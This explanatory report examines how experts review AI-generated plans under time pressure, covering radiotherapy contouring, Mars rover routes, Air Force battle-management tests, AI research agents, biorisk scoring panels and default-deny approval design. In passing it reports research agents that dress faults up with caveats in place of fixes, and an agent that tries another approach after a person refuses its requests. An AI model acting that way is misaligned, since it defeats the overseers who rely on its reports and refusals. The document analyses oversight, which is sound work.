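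The software's design may explain part of the drop in corrections. In the five-organ workflow, physicians could not edit the target directly and had to go back and change the organs it was based on, which may have discouraged small corrections. The hospital also introduced the workflows one after another instead of assigning them at random, so growing experience could also explain some of the drop.

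Kalinauskaite and colleagues conclude that therapists could have handled 89% of the five-organ sessions by themselves. However, the hospital knows which sessions those were only because a physician looked at all of them. Therapists would need to recognise the other 11% themselves before the hospital could stop having a physician check every session. The trial didn't record how long staff waited for a physician to arrive, which is the delay that less physician involvement would most likely shorten.

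### Review sessions booked in advance

Ordinary radiotherapy planning takes days, and the wait for a reviewer can cancel out the time AI saves. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 626 patients from eight radiotherapy departments in England's National Health Service. Organ outlines were typically ready on the day of the planning scan with AI, but took a median of four days without it.

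This lead had disappeared by the end of the review, which both groups reached a median of seven days after the scan. Patients began treatment after 17 days with AI and 15 without, which was not a significant difference. Inverarity and colleagues explain that time savings were often lost because departments booked review sessions at regular intervals. If a department reviews outlines only on Fridays, for example, those ready on Monday are reviewed no sooner than those ready on Thursday.

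AI changed who did the reviewing more than how long patients waited. Oncologists reviewed all the manual outlines but were the first to review only 38% of the AI outlines. Dosimetrists were the first to review the largest share of the rest, followed by therapeutic radiographers. The first reviewers thought 80% of the AI outlines needed minor edits or none.

No department adopted AI during the study, and two of the eight supplied only manual cases, so the study couldn't compare departments before and after adoption. Some departments may also have used the saved time for other work. Still, most had not formally reviewed their procedures since introducing AI, and more frequent review sessions would take little effort to try. They wouldn't help a patient already on the table, whose plan has to be reviewed within minutes.

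### How often a doctor has to be there

From 2015, before AI outlining, UCLA had a doctor at every session, and the median time from the patient entering the room to the start of treatment was 54 minutes. As the programme grew, UCLA gave the job to a "doctor of the day", who also covered other treatment machines. Lamb and colleagues list planners and physicians who were slow to answer their pagers among the causes of delay.

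The doctor on duty often didn't know the patient, so the patient's own physician wrote down dose limits beforehand. If the original plan would break one of those limits that day, the team had to adapt the plan. UCLA also didn't let the software change the tumour's outline, because the doctor on duty might not specialise in that type of cancer.

Würzburg University Hospital in Germany had an oncologist, a physicist and therapists at every adaptive session. In the first year, staff held 400 such sessions and recorded 66 irregularities in adaptive treatment. Routine checks had caught most of them. The most common irregularity was a poor target outline from the software, which occurred 24 times. In three cases, staff had skipped the second scan.

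Wegener and colleagues used these records to update a risk analysis. Staff listed 111 ways the process could fail and scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to detect. They multiplied the three scores to get a risk number of up to 1,000. Even with a qualified doctor at every session, the highest number was 102, for the risk that the patient's usual doctor is unexpectedly unavailable and the stand-in, though trained on the machine, doesn't know the details of this patient's outlines. Staff estimated that structured notes would reduce the number to 61.

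The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida uses less physician time for some lung cancer patients, who have 15 sessions each. Polce, Nasser and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*. An attending physician leads the first session and then at least one a week. Physicists lead the others, with a physician on site in case of trouble. The physicists may correct the organ outlines, but only an attending physician may redraw the target.

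Moffitt also checks the outlines, the plan and the final scan every day for sessions that a physician didn't lead. The radiation can't be undone, but each session delivers only a fifteenth of the total dose, so staff who find a fault can keep it from affecting later sessions. Polce and colleagues describe the procedure and leave patient outcomes to later work, so their paper doesn't show how safe it is.

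**Therapist-led sessions with a doctor on call.** The most detailed evidence for delegating the review comes from bladder cancer treatment at Amsterdam UMC. *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer* (Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues, 2024) describes a year in which the full team attended every session, followed by a stage in which two therapists ran most sessions alone. Before working independently, therapists practised on a simulator, passed an examination and completed ten supervised sessions with patients. A traffic-light protocol helped them decide when to call for help.

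In the second stage, the oncologist and physicist attended only the first of each patient's 20 sessions. Therapists ran 220 of the 280 sessions without them and called for help in another 46. They needed an oncologist in 23 of those 46, often to answer a question about the small bowel. Average session time fell from 27.6 to 24.1 minutes, and the top of the range fell from 41 to 29, so waiting for on-call staff probably didn't cause long delays. The team also had another year of experience by then, which may explain much of the improvement.

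An oncologist later checked the therapists' tumour outlines from 84 sessions and would have drawn 51 of them much the same way, moved 22 by less than 3 millimetres and moved 11 by 3 to 6 millimetres. In all 84 sessions, the tumour was within the area that received the full dose. This is good evidence that the therapists' outlines were acceptable, though it comes from one kind of check on 14 patients at one hospital.

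Other studies give stronger evidence of the therapists' skill than of the gain in speed. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of CTV contour adaptations by radiation therapists* found that differences between therapists' and oncologists' prostate outlines were not statistically significant and had minimal effect on the dose. In *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*, therapist-led sessions cut the average time for adapting the plan from 28 to 25 minutes for one group of prostate patients, but made no significant difference for three other groups.

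The Würzburg staff also scored a therapist-only workflow like Amsterdam's and expected about the same overall risk as with the full team. The risk score for the unfamiliar stand-in fell from 102 to 83, probably because therapists stay at the same machine and get to know the patients. But these scores were only opinions, because the hospital had never tried this workflow.

*Proposal and Evaluation of a Physician-Free, Real-Time On-Table Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Ricci, Rineer and colleagues, 2022) went further, but only in simulation. If a plan broke a dose limit, the workflow would stop and a physician would be called. Otherwise treatment would go ahead, and a physician would review it afterward. To test this, three therapists and a research fellow in Orlando each adapted two sessions for each of ten former patients, producing 80 plans.

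Eight of the 80 plans broke a limit, so a physician would have seen them in time. Ricci and colleagues then recalculated the doses using organ outlines drawn by a specialist, and found that two plans that had passed the first check were unacceptable. The workflow would therefore have delivered an acceptable plan or called a physician in 78 of 80 cases (97.5%).

Both missed plans were for the same patient, who had a complicated anal cancer, so the average understates the risk for that patient. Of the 80 plans, eight were for this patient, and the check missed a serious problem in two of those eight. It missed them because it measured the dose to the organs as the therapist had drawn them. If the therapist leaves a loop of bowel out of the outline, the program doesn't count the radiation the loop receives. Any automatic check that relies on the same outlines as the plan will have this weakness.

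The bowel was a problem in all these places. In Orlando, the plans that failed when checked against the specialist's outlines gave the bowel too much radiation. Therapists in Amsterdam called oncologists about it, and in Berlin about three quarters of the AI's bowel outlines needed intermediate or major corrections. A hospital that can't have a doctor at every session might prioritise patients whose bowel lies close to the tumour.

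The four arrangements make very different demands on a doctor. The table converts them to a course of 20 sessions, five a week.

| When a doctor takes part | Sessions out of 20 | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Every session (Würzburg) | 20 | Hospital's procedure |
| First session, then weekly (Moffitt) | At least 4 | Hospital's procedure, scaled up from 15 sessions |
| First session, then on call (Amsterdam) | 2.6 on average | 280 sessions with patients |
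| Only if the plan breaks a dose limit (Orlando) | 2 on average | 80 simulated plans |

These figures leave out the checks after treatment. Amsterdam's oncologists, for example, checked target coverage afterward for each patient's first five sessions. Delegation therefore replaces some urgent reviews with ones a doctor can do that evening, which helps with availability even if it saves few hours overall. It works best when the first reviewer knows when to call the doctor, and when one bad session does limited harm.

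In *Online adaptive radiotherapy*, a review that argues for therapist-led treatment, Shepherd, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that some places legally reserve decisions about the plan for doctors or physicists, while Canada, Australia, the UK and several other European countries more readily let therapists make them. They also recommend that therapists requalify after a long absence or a software upgrade, which seems sensible because an upgrade could change the kinds of mistakes the AI makes.

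### What plan checks miss

Agreement between therapists and oncologists doesn't show how many serious faults either would catch. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would catch mistakes planted in automated plans. Their planning software outlines the organs and calculates the dose by itself, but a person must enter the prescribed dose and the margin around the target. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate cancer plans, five of which contained a wrong entry. They had the hospital's standard instructions, which gave the correct values, but not the form on which somebody had entered the wrong ones.

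By the paper's count, the physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct one, but the 80% is based on only two or three planted errors (the paper's text and table disagree on the number). They did much worse on margins. Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed every error. The other three caught every error but raised many false alarms, passing only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans whose margins were right. In an adaptive session, a reviewer who passed only 13% would stop nearly every sound plan while the patient waited.

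The wrong margins were hard to see because the plans met their goals for the target the software had been given. When the plans were measured against the correct target, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate area fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of radiation dose), below the goal of at least 57. To notice the error, a physicist had to measure a margin of a few millimetres in three dimensions or recreate it with another program, which gave slightly different results.

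For half the plans, the researchers added "NonStandardMargin" or "StandardMargin" to the target's name. The labels made no difference, and the physicists didn't seem to pay much attention to them. Court and colleagues now favour preventing the mistake, with default margins for each hospital and a warning when somebody changes them. Reviewers could then spend their time on faults that the software can't prevent.

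This was a small test at one hospital, but earlier studies also found that physicists' checks miss many errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two in which physicists caught 63% and 67% of errors, and *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* cites a figure of 38% for errors that the check could have detected. Hospitals catch more errors by combining several checks. In one of the studies that the checklist paper cites, physicists, physicians, therapists and dose measurements together caught 97% of errors before they affected a patient.

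If three checks each catch 63% of errors, independently of one another, they catch 95% together, while any two catch 86%. Real checks probably miss some of the same errors, so adding a third would help less than this.

Adaptive sessions lack some of the usual checks. Lamb and colleagues explain that staff can't test the plan on a dummy first, because the patient would have to get off the table and the anatomy might change. There is also no time for an uninvolved physicist to review the outlines, as one does in ordinary planning at UCLA. The hospital partly replaced these checks with software that compares the new plan with the original. If the target's volume has changed by more than 10%, for instance, the physicist confirms that the physician intended it. A hospital whose ordinary planning catches 97% of errors therefore can't assume that its adaptive sessions do too.

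None of these studies planted faults in adaptive plans and gave reviewers only the few minutes they would have with a patient on the table. Amsterdam and Orlando already had simulators on which staff could practise whole sessions. Both could use these simulators to measure how many serious faults an oncologist catches in a three-minute target check, and whether a trained therapist catches as many.

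## How experts reviewed AI plans for Mars drives, air operations and research

Outside radiotherapy, most documented cases of experts reviewing AI plans are demonstrations or experiments. They differ in how much of the checking a computer could do. Engineers ran a Mars rover's route through a detailed simulation, while researchers who judged AI-written papers relied mainly on their own knowledge.

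### Two drives on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, following routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. The evidence comes from two organisations with an interest in the result. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, published *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and Anthropic published *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

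A rover route is a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. They are usually no more than 100 metres apart. For 28 years, human planners had chosen the waypoints on NASA's Mars missions. They can't steer a rover while it drives, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach it. Perseverance can avoid obstacles between waypoints but can't plan far ahead. Engineers have good reason to check a route before they send it, because in 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

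JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path out of ten-metre segments. It criticised and revised its own waypoints before the engineers saw them.

The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, which they also use for routes that people plan. They checked over 500,000 variables to predict where the rover would be, look for hazards and confirm that the commands would work with its software.

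The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. At one point the rover had to pass through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. A reviewer is more useful if she has evidence that the AI lacked, since one with only Claude's images might have left that stretch alone. NASA JPL says the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", which is hard to reconcile with the engineers' use of ground images unless it refers only to the data from orbit.

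Neither account gives the length of the review or the number of changes engineers usually make to a colleague's route, so it is hard to know how good a route with "minor changes" is. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability. If one in five of Claude's routes failed, there would still be a 64% chance of two successes in a row.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. The saving could be smaller if the estimate leaves out checking. If a route takes four hours to plan and one to check, halving the planning time would cut the total from five hours to three. But if engineers also spent twice as long checking an AI's route as a colleague's, the total would only fall to four.

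### Air operations: options in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second and third, software proposed *courses of action* (alternative ways to carry out a mission), and people judged whether the proposals would work.

The second experiment took place in Las Vegas in July. Seven teams, six of them from industry, had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single adjustment to the software would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70%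 to over 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer with no connection to the AI model, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said not all of the software's options would have worked. For example, it recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloudy weather. He called such errors subtle rather than blatant, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks, and expected that a person would have to confirm the options for the foreseeable future.

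The eight seconds don't include that confirmation. Looking at 6,000 solutions for ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours, and ten seconds is probably too short to notice that a sensor doesn't suit the weather. But a commander who needs only one workable option per problem can stop at the first good one. If 70% of the options are sound and she always judges correctly, she has to look at an average of 1.4 per problem.

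Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks options one at a time until she accepts one, catching half of the faulty options and never rejecting a sound one. If 30% of the options are faulty, the one she accepts has about an 18% chance of being faulty. If only 3% are faulty, the chance is about 1.5%. This assumes that the faults are independent, which is doubtful when one program wrote all the options. If the software ignores clouds, every option may have the same fault, and a reviewer who misses it in the first will probably miss it in the others.

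Battle managers, the officers who direct such operations, would have to fit the review of an AI's plan around their other work. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that when the general sat at one of their screens during the third experiment, he was struck by how much incoming information they had to handle.

The third experiment, in September, covered broader plans, such as moving aircraft to other bases or supporting a bomber along different routes. American, Canadian and British operators took part. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the software produced options in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's options were viable and tactically valid in 97% of cases, compared with only 48% for people's options.

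This comparison somewhat favors the software, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Air Force training also doesn't typically cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the crews might have done better on a familiar problem. Henley doesn't report who judged the options, how many they judged or how long the judging took.

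Weather is a more serious gap. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is unclear whether they also included clouds that could block a sensor's view. A score of 97% therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the fault the general described.

The organisers watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and saw none. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Presumably an option can count as viable and still need work before anyone flies it. In that case the reviewer also has to finish the plan, and any comparison with the 19 minutes should include the time this takes.

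Even so, faster drafting could leave much more time for review. If a decision is due in 20 minutes, a crew that needs 19 to write its own options has one minute to check them. With the software, the crew has 19 minutes for checking. Ten options would get less than two minutes each, so the crew would probably do better to choose the two most promising and spend about nine minutes on each.

### Research judged by people who knew the question

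In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if it were a submission to a leading AI conference.

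This was a review of finished work. The reviewers couldn't stop a bad experiment, because the agents had already run it.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute found the first paper's choice of methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. Both agents had relied too much on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

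These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they needed almost no time to learn the background. Kirgis and colleagues still say grading in such depth takes days, which is why they could study only two papers.

The agents also got reviews from AI systems, including a copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, these self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults the experts later found. For example, the AI reviewer and the human expert both noticed that the first agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They usually responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. When an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

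This suggests that an expert with little time could usefully start from an AI's list of possible faults and decide which are fatal, though she might then stop looking for others. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell how well the AI reviewers judged quality, because both papers were poor and a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Reviewing the agents' plans on the first day might not have saved either project, because the authors thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, and would probably have approved them. But the first agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. An expert would have had to review the changed plan at that point, possibly in the middle of the night, to save most of the remaining time.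 For a long project, one approval at the start isn't enough, and an agent should ask for another review when it drops a major part of its plan.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this. Blind review has problems too. Two committees that judged the same NeurIPS conference submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, given the low scores and specific criticisms. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

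### Panels that score plans for dangerous misuse

Some AI developers and researchers test whether AI could help people plan a biological attack. Participants write plans with and without AI, and panels of experts score how workable the plans are. The panels don't decide whether to approve the plans, but they show how to organise expert judgement when no one can safely try a plan out.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. It used AI models from the summer of 2023, so its findings about AI are out of date, but its scoring method is still worth knowing. Fifteen teams each wrote a plan over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The main panel had eight experts, four in biology and four in security, who rated each plan's feasibility in their own field from 1 (unworkable)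 to 9 (flawless).

The researchers combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 in one field and 1 in the other gets a 3, while an ordinary average would give it a 5. This makes sense when a plan needs both parts to work. For example, it would mark down a water plan that has perfect hydraulics but ignores the microbiology.

The experts followed a *Delphi method*, in which people give their own judgements, hear each other's reasons and then judge again. They submitted first scores before a two-day meeting. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasons first, followed by the one who had given the highest, and then the others added anything new. They all then gave final scores. If the panel met for eight hours a day, it had about 70 minutes for each of the 14 plans it discussed, or about nine hours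 of expert time per plan, not counting the reading beforehand.

The fifteenth team started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, without the discussion held for the other plans. It got the highest score, 5.24, ahead of another team's 5.11. But the discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar drop, the late plan would have scored about 4.7 and lost first place.

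The lower scores weren't necessarily more accurate. The experts may have learned about real flaws from each other, or the lowest score may have influenced them because they heard the reasons for it first. Either way, an organisation that gives urgent plans a shorter review shouldn't compare the scores of those plans directly with the scores of others.

Anthropic's trials used a detailed scoring guide. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan, and biodefence experts graded its key steps and counted critical failures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that each group had 8 to 10 participants and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. Counting critical failures separately is sensible because one of them can ruin a plan that otherwise scores well. A guide also lets experts do some of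 their thinking in advance, though it may not cover a fault that nobody foresaw.

Experts can disagree widely even when they use the same scale. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them. Two chemistry experts thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero. If only one of the three had been available, Anthropic could have got either answer.

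In a separate exercise on defensive research, the same graders scored all five teams, so no team benefited from a more lenient grader. The graders couldn't reliably distinguish specialists' plans from those of generalists who also had AI help. Specialists still had a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model hadn't flagged.

Anthropic also found that the model's first plans were too optimistic and that it readily revised them when challenged. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A few pointed questions may therefore be a good use of a short review, provided the reviewer checks the answers, because a model that revises its plans this readily might also abandon a correct step.

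*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological ("CB") risks, agrees with the company's overall conclusion. But it objects that the assessment relies heavily on slow, subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemistry. It warns that such reviews may become impractical as AI development speeds up, and recommends recruiting more experts and building more automated tests.

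### What a simulator can check

A simulator uses a model of the relevant part of the world to calculate what would happen if people carried out a plan. It can do long calculations that a reviewer has no time for, such as checking 500,000 variables before a Mars drive, which no engineer could do by hand. Simpler software can also do useful checks. For example, a program could have detected that both of the agents' research papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, without using any of an expert's time.

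A simulator can only find faults that its model covers. If the water company's simulator is set up to treat an old valve as closing fully, it will pass a plan that depends on that valve. An engineer who remembers the valve jamming last winter can change that setting and run the plan again. The simulator then recalculates the pressure at the hospital in seconds, a calculation that might have taken her most of an hour by hand. The Air Force's organisers did something similar when they closed airfields manually and let the experiment continue.

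A plan or paper can have other faults even when its calculations are correct. The research agents provided code to reproduce every result in their papers. Running it could confirm the numbers, but a specialist still had to judge whether such small, artificial datasets could answer the question. Similarly, a simulator won't flag that a water plan leaves out a warning to dialysis patients unless somebody has set it up to check for one.

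Simulation helps most if the reviewer spends the time it saves on faults like these. In the earlier invented case, 30 of every 100 plans have a serious fault and a half-hour review catches about a third of them, so the expert alone misses about 20. If a simulator catches 15 before she starts and she catches a third of the rest, only 10 get through. She might catch fewer, because the remaining faults are the ones the simulator couldn't find. If she treats a successful simulation as proof that the plan is safe and stops looking, all 15 of the remaining faulty plans get through.

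## Deciding which plans wait for an expert, and what happens when none is free

An organisation that gets more plans than its experts can review in time has to decide which ones need an expert. The water company could first sort each plan by how much harm a fault could do, how easily the crews could undo it, and how much the plan differs from ones they have carried out before. If the plan needs an expert, the company then compares how long a verdict will probably take with how long it can safely wait. Based on that comparison, it reviews the plan, holds it, carries out a narrower version or refuses it.

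### Sorting by harm, reversibility and novelty

Written rules can settle the clearest cases without an expert. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. Rules that forbid dangerous actions apply first and override everything else. Other rules then allow low-risk actions, and a person decides on the rest. The water company might forbid any plan that cuts off the hospital, allow any that changes a pump's speed by less than 5%, and have an engineer judge the others.

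*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because a mistake that people can undo does no lasting harm. The company should apply this criterion to a plan's effects rather than its steps. For example, a crew can reopen a valve in minutes, but if closing it sent contaminated water into homes, people may already have drunk the water.

Novelty matters because the company has no record of how often unfamiliar plans fail, and its estimate of the possible harm may also be wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists novelty among the grounds for sending a case to a person, along with consequence, reversibility, disagreement among automated monitors, the quality of the evidence and whether a qualified person is available. Jarmak advises against merging these factors into one unexplained risk score. An engineer who sees only "risk: 74"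 has to work out what the problem might be.

Sorting rules that look precise can take up a lot of expert time. Jarmak points out that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms for every million such actions. If each takes a person ten minutes to dismiss, the total is almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. An organisation should convert a rule's error rate into hours of review before adopting it.

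### Comparing the wait with the time available

Besanson's SARC framework uses a queueing formula to estimate the wait for an expert and compares it with the action's reversibility window (how long people can still undo it without added cost). If the wait is longer than the window, the organisation can add staff, escalate earlier, ban the action outright or refuse any action that no expert reviews in time. Escalating earlier can lengthen the queue if the new rule also flags more actions.

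The company should estimate the chance of getting a verdict within the window. Comparing the window with the average wait is too optimistic, because the formula leaves out the time the review itself takes and many plans wait longer than average. In the queueing example, one-hour reviews of every plan give a mean wait of one hour, but if the company has two hours, 37% of plans would get their verdict too late.

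It also has to apply the right time limit. Before the crews start, the limit is the lead time, because there is nothing to undo yet. Once they start, the limit is the reversibility window. Suppose the crews close a valve at 11:00 and can reopen it without trouble until noon. An engineer who becomes free at 11:15 is too late to approve the plan in advance, but she still has 45 minutes in which a review could prevent any harm.

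| Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|
| An expert will probably finish in time | Reviews the plan |
| No expert will finish in time, but waiting does little harm | Holds the plan until one is free |
| Waiting does harm, but part of the plan is safe and easy to undo | Carries out that part and holds the rest |
| Waiting does harm, and no part of the plan is safe enough | Refuses the plan and uses a fallback |

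A plan can go out of date while the company holds it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, deals with this by rechecking an action after a person has approved it and before it runs. If the contamination has passed the pumping station since the engineer read the plan, her approval should no longer count. Jarmak adds that an organisation must specify whether one step, the whole plan or every agent stops during the wait. If an agent keeps working, the expert may refuse a step that later steps already depend on.

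Narrowing works only if the crews, or the agent, stay within the approved part. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the reviewer a fixed package, including the plan, its predicted side effects and the alternatives, and then allows only what she approved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one person described refusing several of an agent's requests, only for the agent to try another approach. An engineer who refuses a plan should therefore state both the result she wants to prevent, such as low pressure at the hospital, and the valve the crew must leave alone.

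### When nobody answers in time

*Default-deny* is the rule that a plan counts as refused if no reviewer has ruled on it in time. Besanson requires it whenever no operator can deal with a case within the reversibility window. In the framework's main example, an AI agent wants to issue a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The system holds the order and asks a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse it. If the manager doesn't respond, the system refuses the order. (Since the order hasn't gone out yet, the 600 seconds are really a lead time.)

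The argument for default-deny is that letting unanswered requests go ahead removes human review just when the most cases need it. If the queue is long enough, every request goes ahead without review. In the queueing example, where reviews take one hour and decisions are due after two, about 20 of every 100 plans proceed with an undetected serious fault if late plans go ahead, compared with about 9 under default-deny.

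Under default-deny, the company also refuses about 26 sound plans per 100 because nobody reviewed them in time. This may be tolerable in procurement, where a manager can approve the same order the next day. Besanson tested the framework only on a simulated procurement task, so the results don't show how default-deny would work where a day's delay is dangerous.

Other designs leave the choice open. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation decide whether an unanswered request ends or stays on hold, and *The Agent Operating System* calls for a "safe default" set by policy. This flexibility is useful, but it requires somebody to work out in advance which default is safe.

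### When refusal does harm

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

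Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The surge also left a 911 dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Stopping is usually a safe default for one car that needs help, but many stopped cars can block a city's roads, so an organisation can't assume that waiting is harmless. The power cut made many cars need help at the same time, much as a storm can produce several urgent water plans at once. The help consisted of quick confirmations rather than expert reviews, so the case is little guide to how long a specialist would take.

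Refusing an unreviewed plan is the worse choice when *D*, the harm from doing nothing, is greater than *p* × *H*, the average harm from going ahead. Here *p* is the chance that the plan has a serious fault, and *H* is the harm if the company carries out a faulty plan. Suppose *p* is 30%, a faulty rerouting would cost $10 million, and leaving the contaminated water flowing would cost $5 million. Going ahead would then cost $3 million on average, so default-deny would cost the company an extra $2 million.

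The best reply to this objection is to agree on a fallback in advance. The company might decide that, if nobody can review a plan in time, crews will shut the reservoir's outlet and send water tankers to the hospital. It could then refuse the AI's plan without leaving people to drink the water. If the fallback costs $1 million, it is better than either refusing the plan and doing nothing or going ahead without review. Experts can review the fallback beforehand, when they have time, so it should be much less likely to contain a fault than a plan the AI wrote four minutes ago.

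*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that people set limits for urgent decisions in advance, in the form of an "action envelope". An accountable person decides which reversible actions the AI system may take by itself, and people check a sample afterward. Any action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it is too urgent to wait, the system can't take it. Only people may change the envelope, since an AI system that could widen it would have no real limits.

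Waymo made a similar change after the power cut. It said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, as a precaution, and was now adapting them to a much larger fleet.

Some emergencies will fit neither the plan nor the fallback, so people should also have a way to bypass the rule. Jarmak recommends recording who used the bypass, why, how far the exception went, what evidence they had and what follow-up they must do. Without such a record, people under pressure may come to treat the rule as optional.

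### Approval in stages and in advance

An expert with 15 minutes may be able to approve the start of a plan even if she can't judge all of it. The water company's engineer could let the crews isolate the reservoir, a step they can reverse, and wait to decide on flushing the pipes until she sees the first gauge readings. The second review may then be easier because she will have measurements where she previously had only predictions. Approving a plan in stages doesn't work if the first step commits the company to the others, for example by draining a tank that only the later steps would refill.

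An organisation can also relax its approval rules for an AI system in stages, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends basing this on the system's demonstrated performance. Jarmak would extend an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of actions, and wouldn't count a good record in one class as evidence for another. An AI that schedules pump maintenance well may still be bad at rerouting drinking water.

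The company needs a long record of sound plans before it can place much trust in the AI. If 59 plans in a row have no serious fault, the company can be 95% confident that the AI's rate of serious faults is below 5%. At one plan a week, that takes more than a year. The 5% limit also holds only if reviewers catch every serious fault. If they spend an hour on each plan and miss almost half of the faulty ones, as in the earlier invented case, the company can conclude from 59 approvals only that the rate is below about 9%, with the same confidence.

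Approving whole classes of action beforehand could save more time, but people may be reluctant to commit themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

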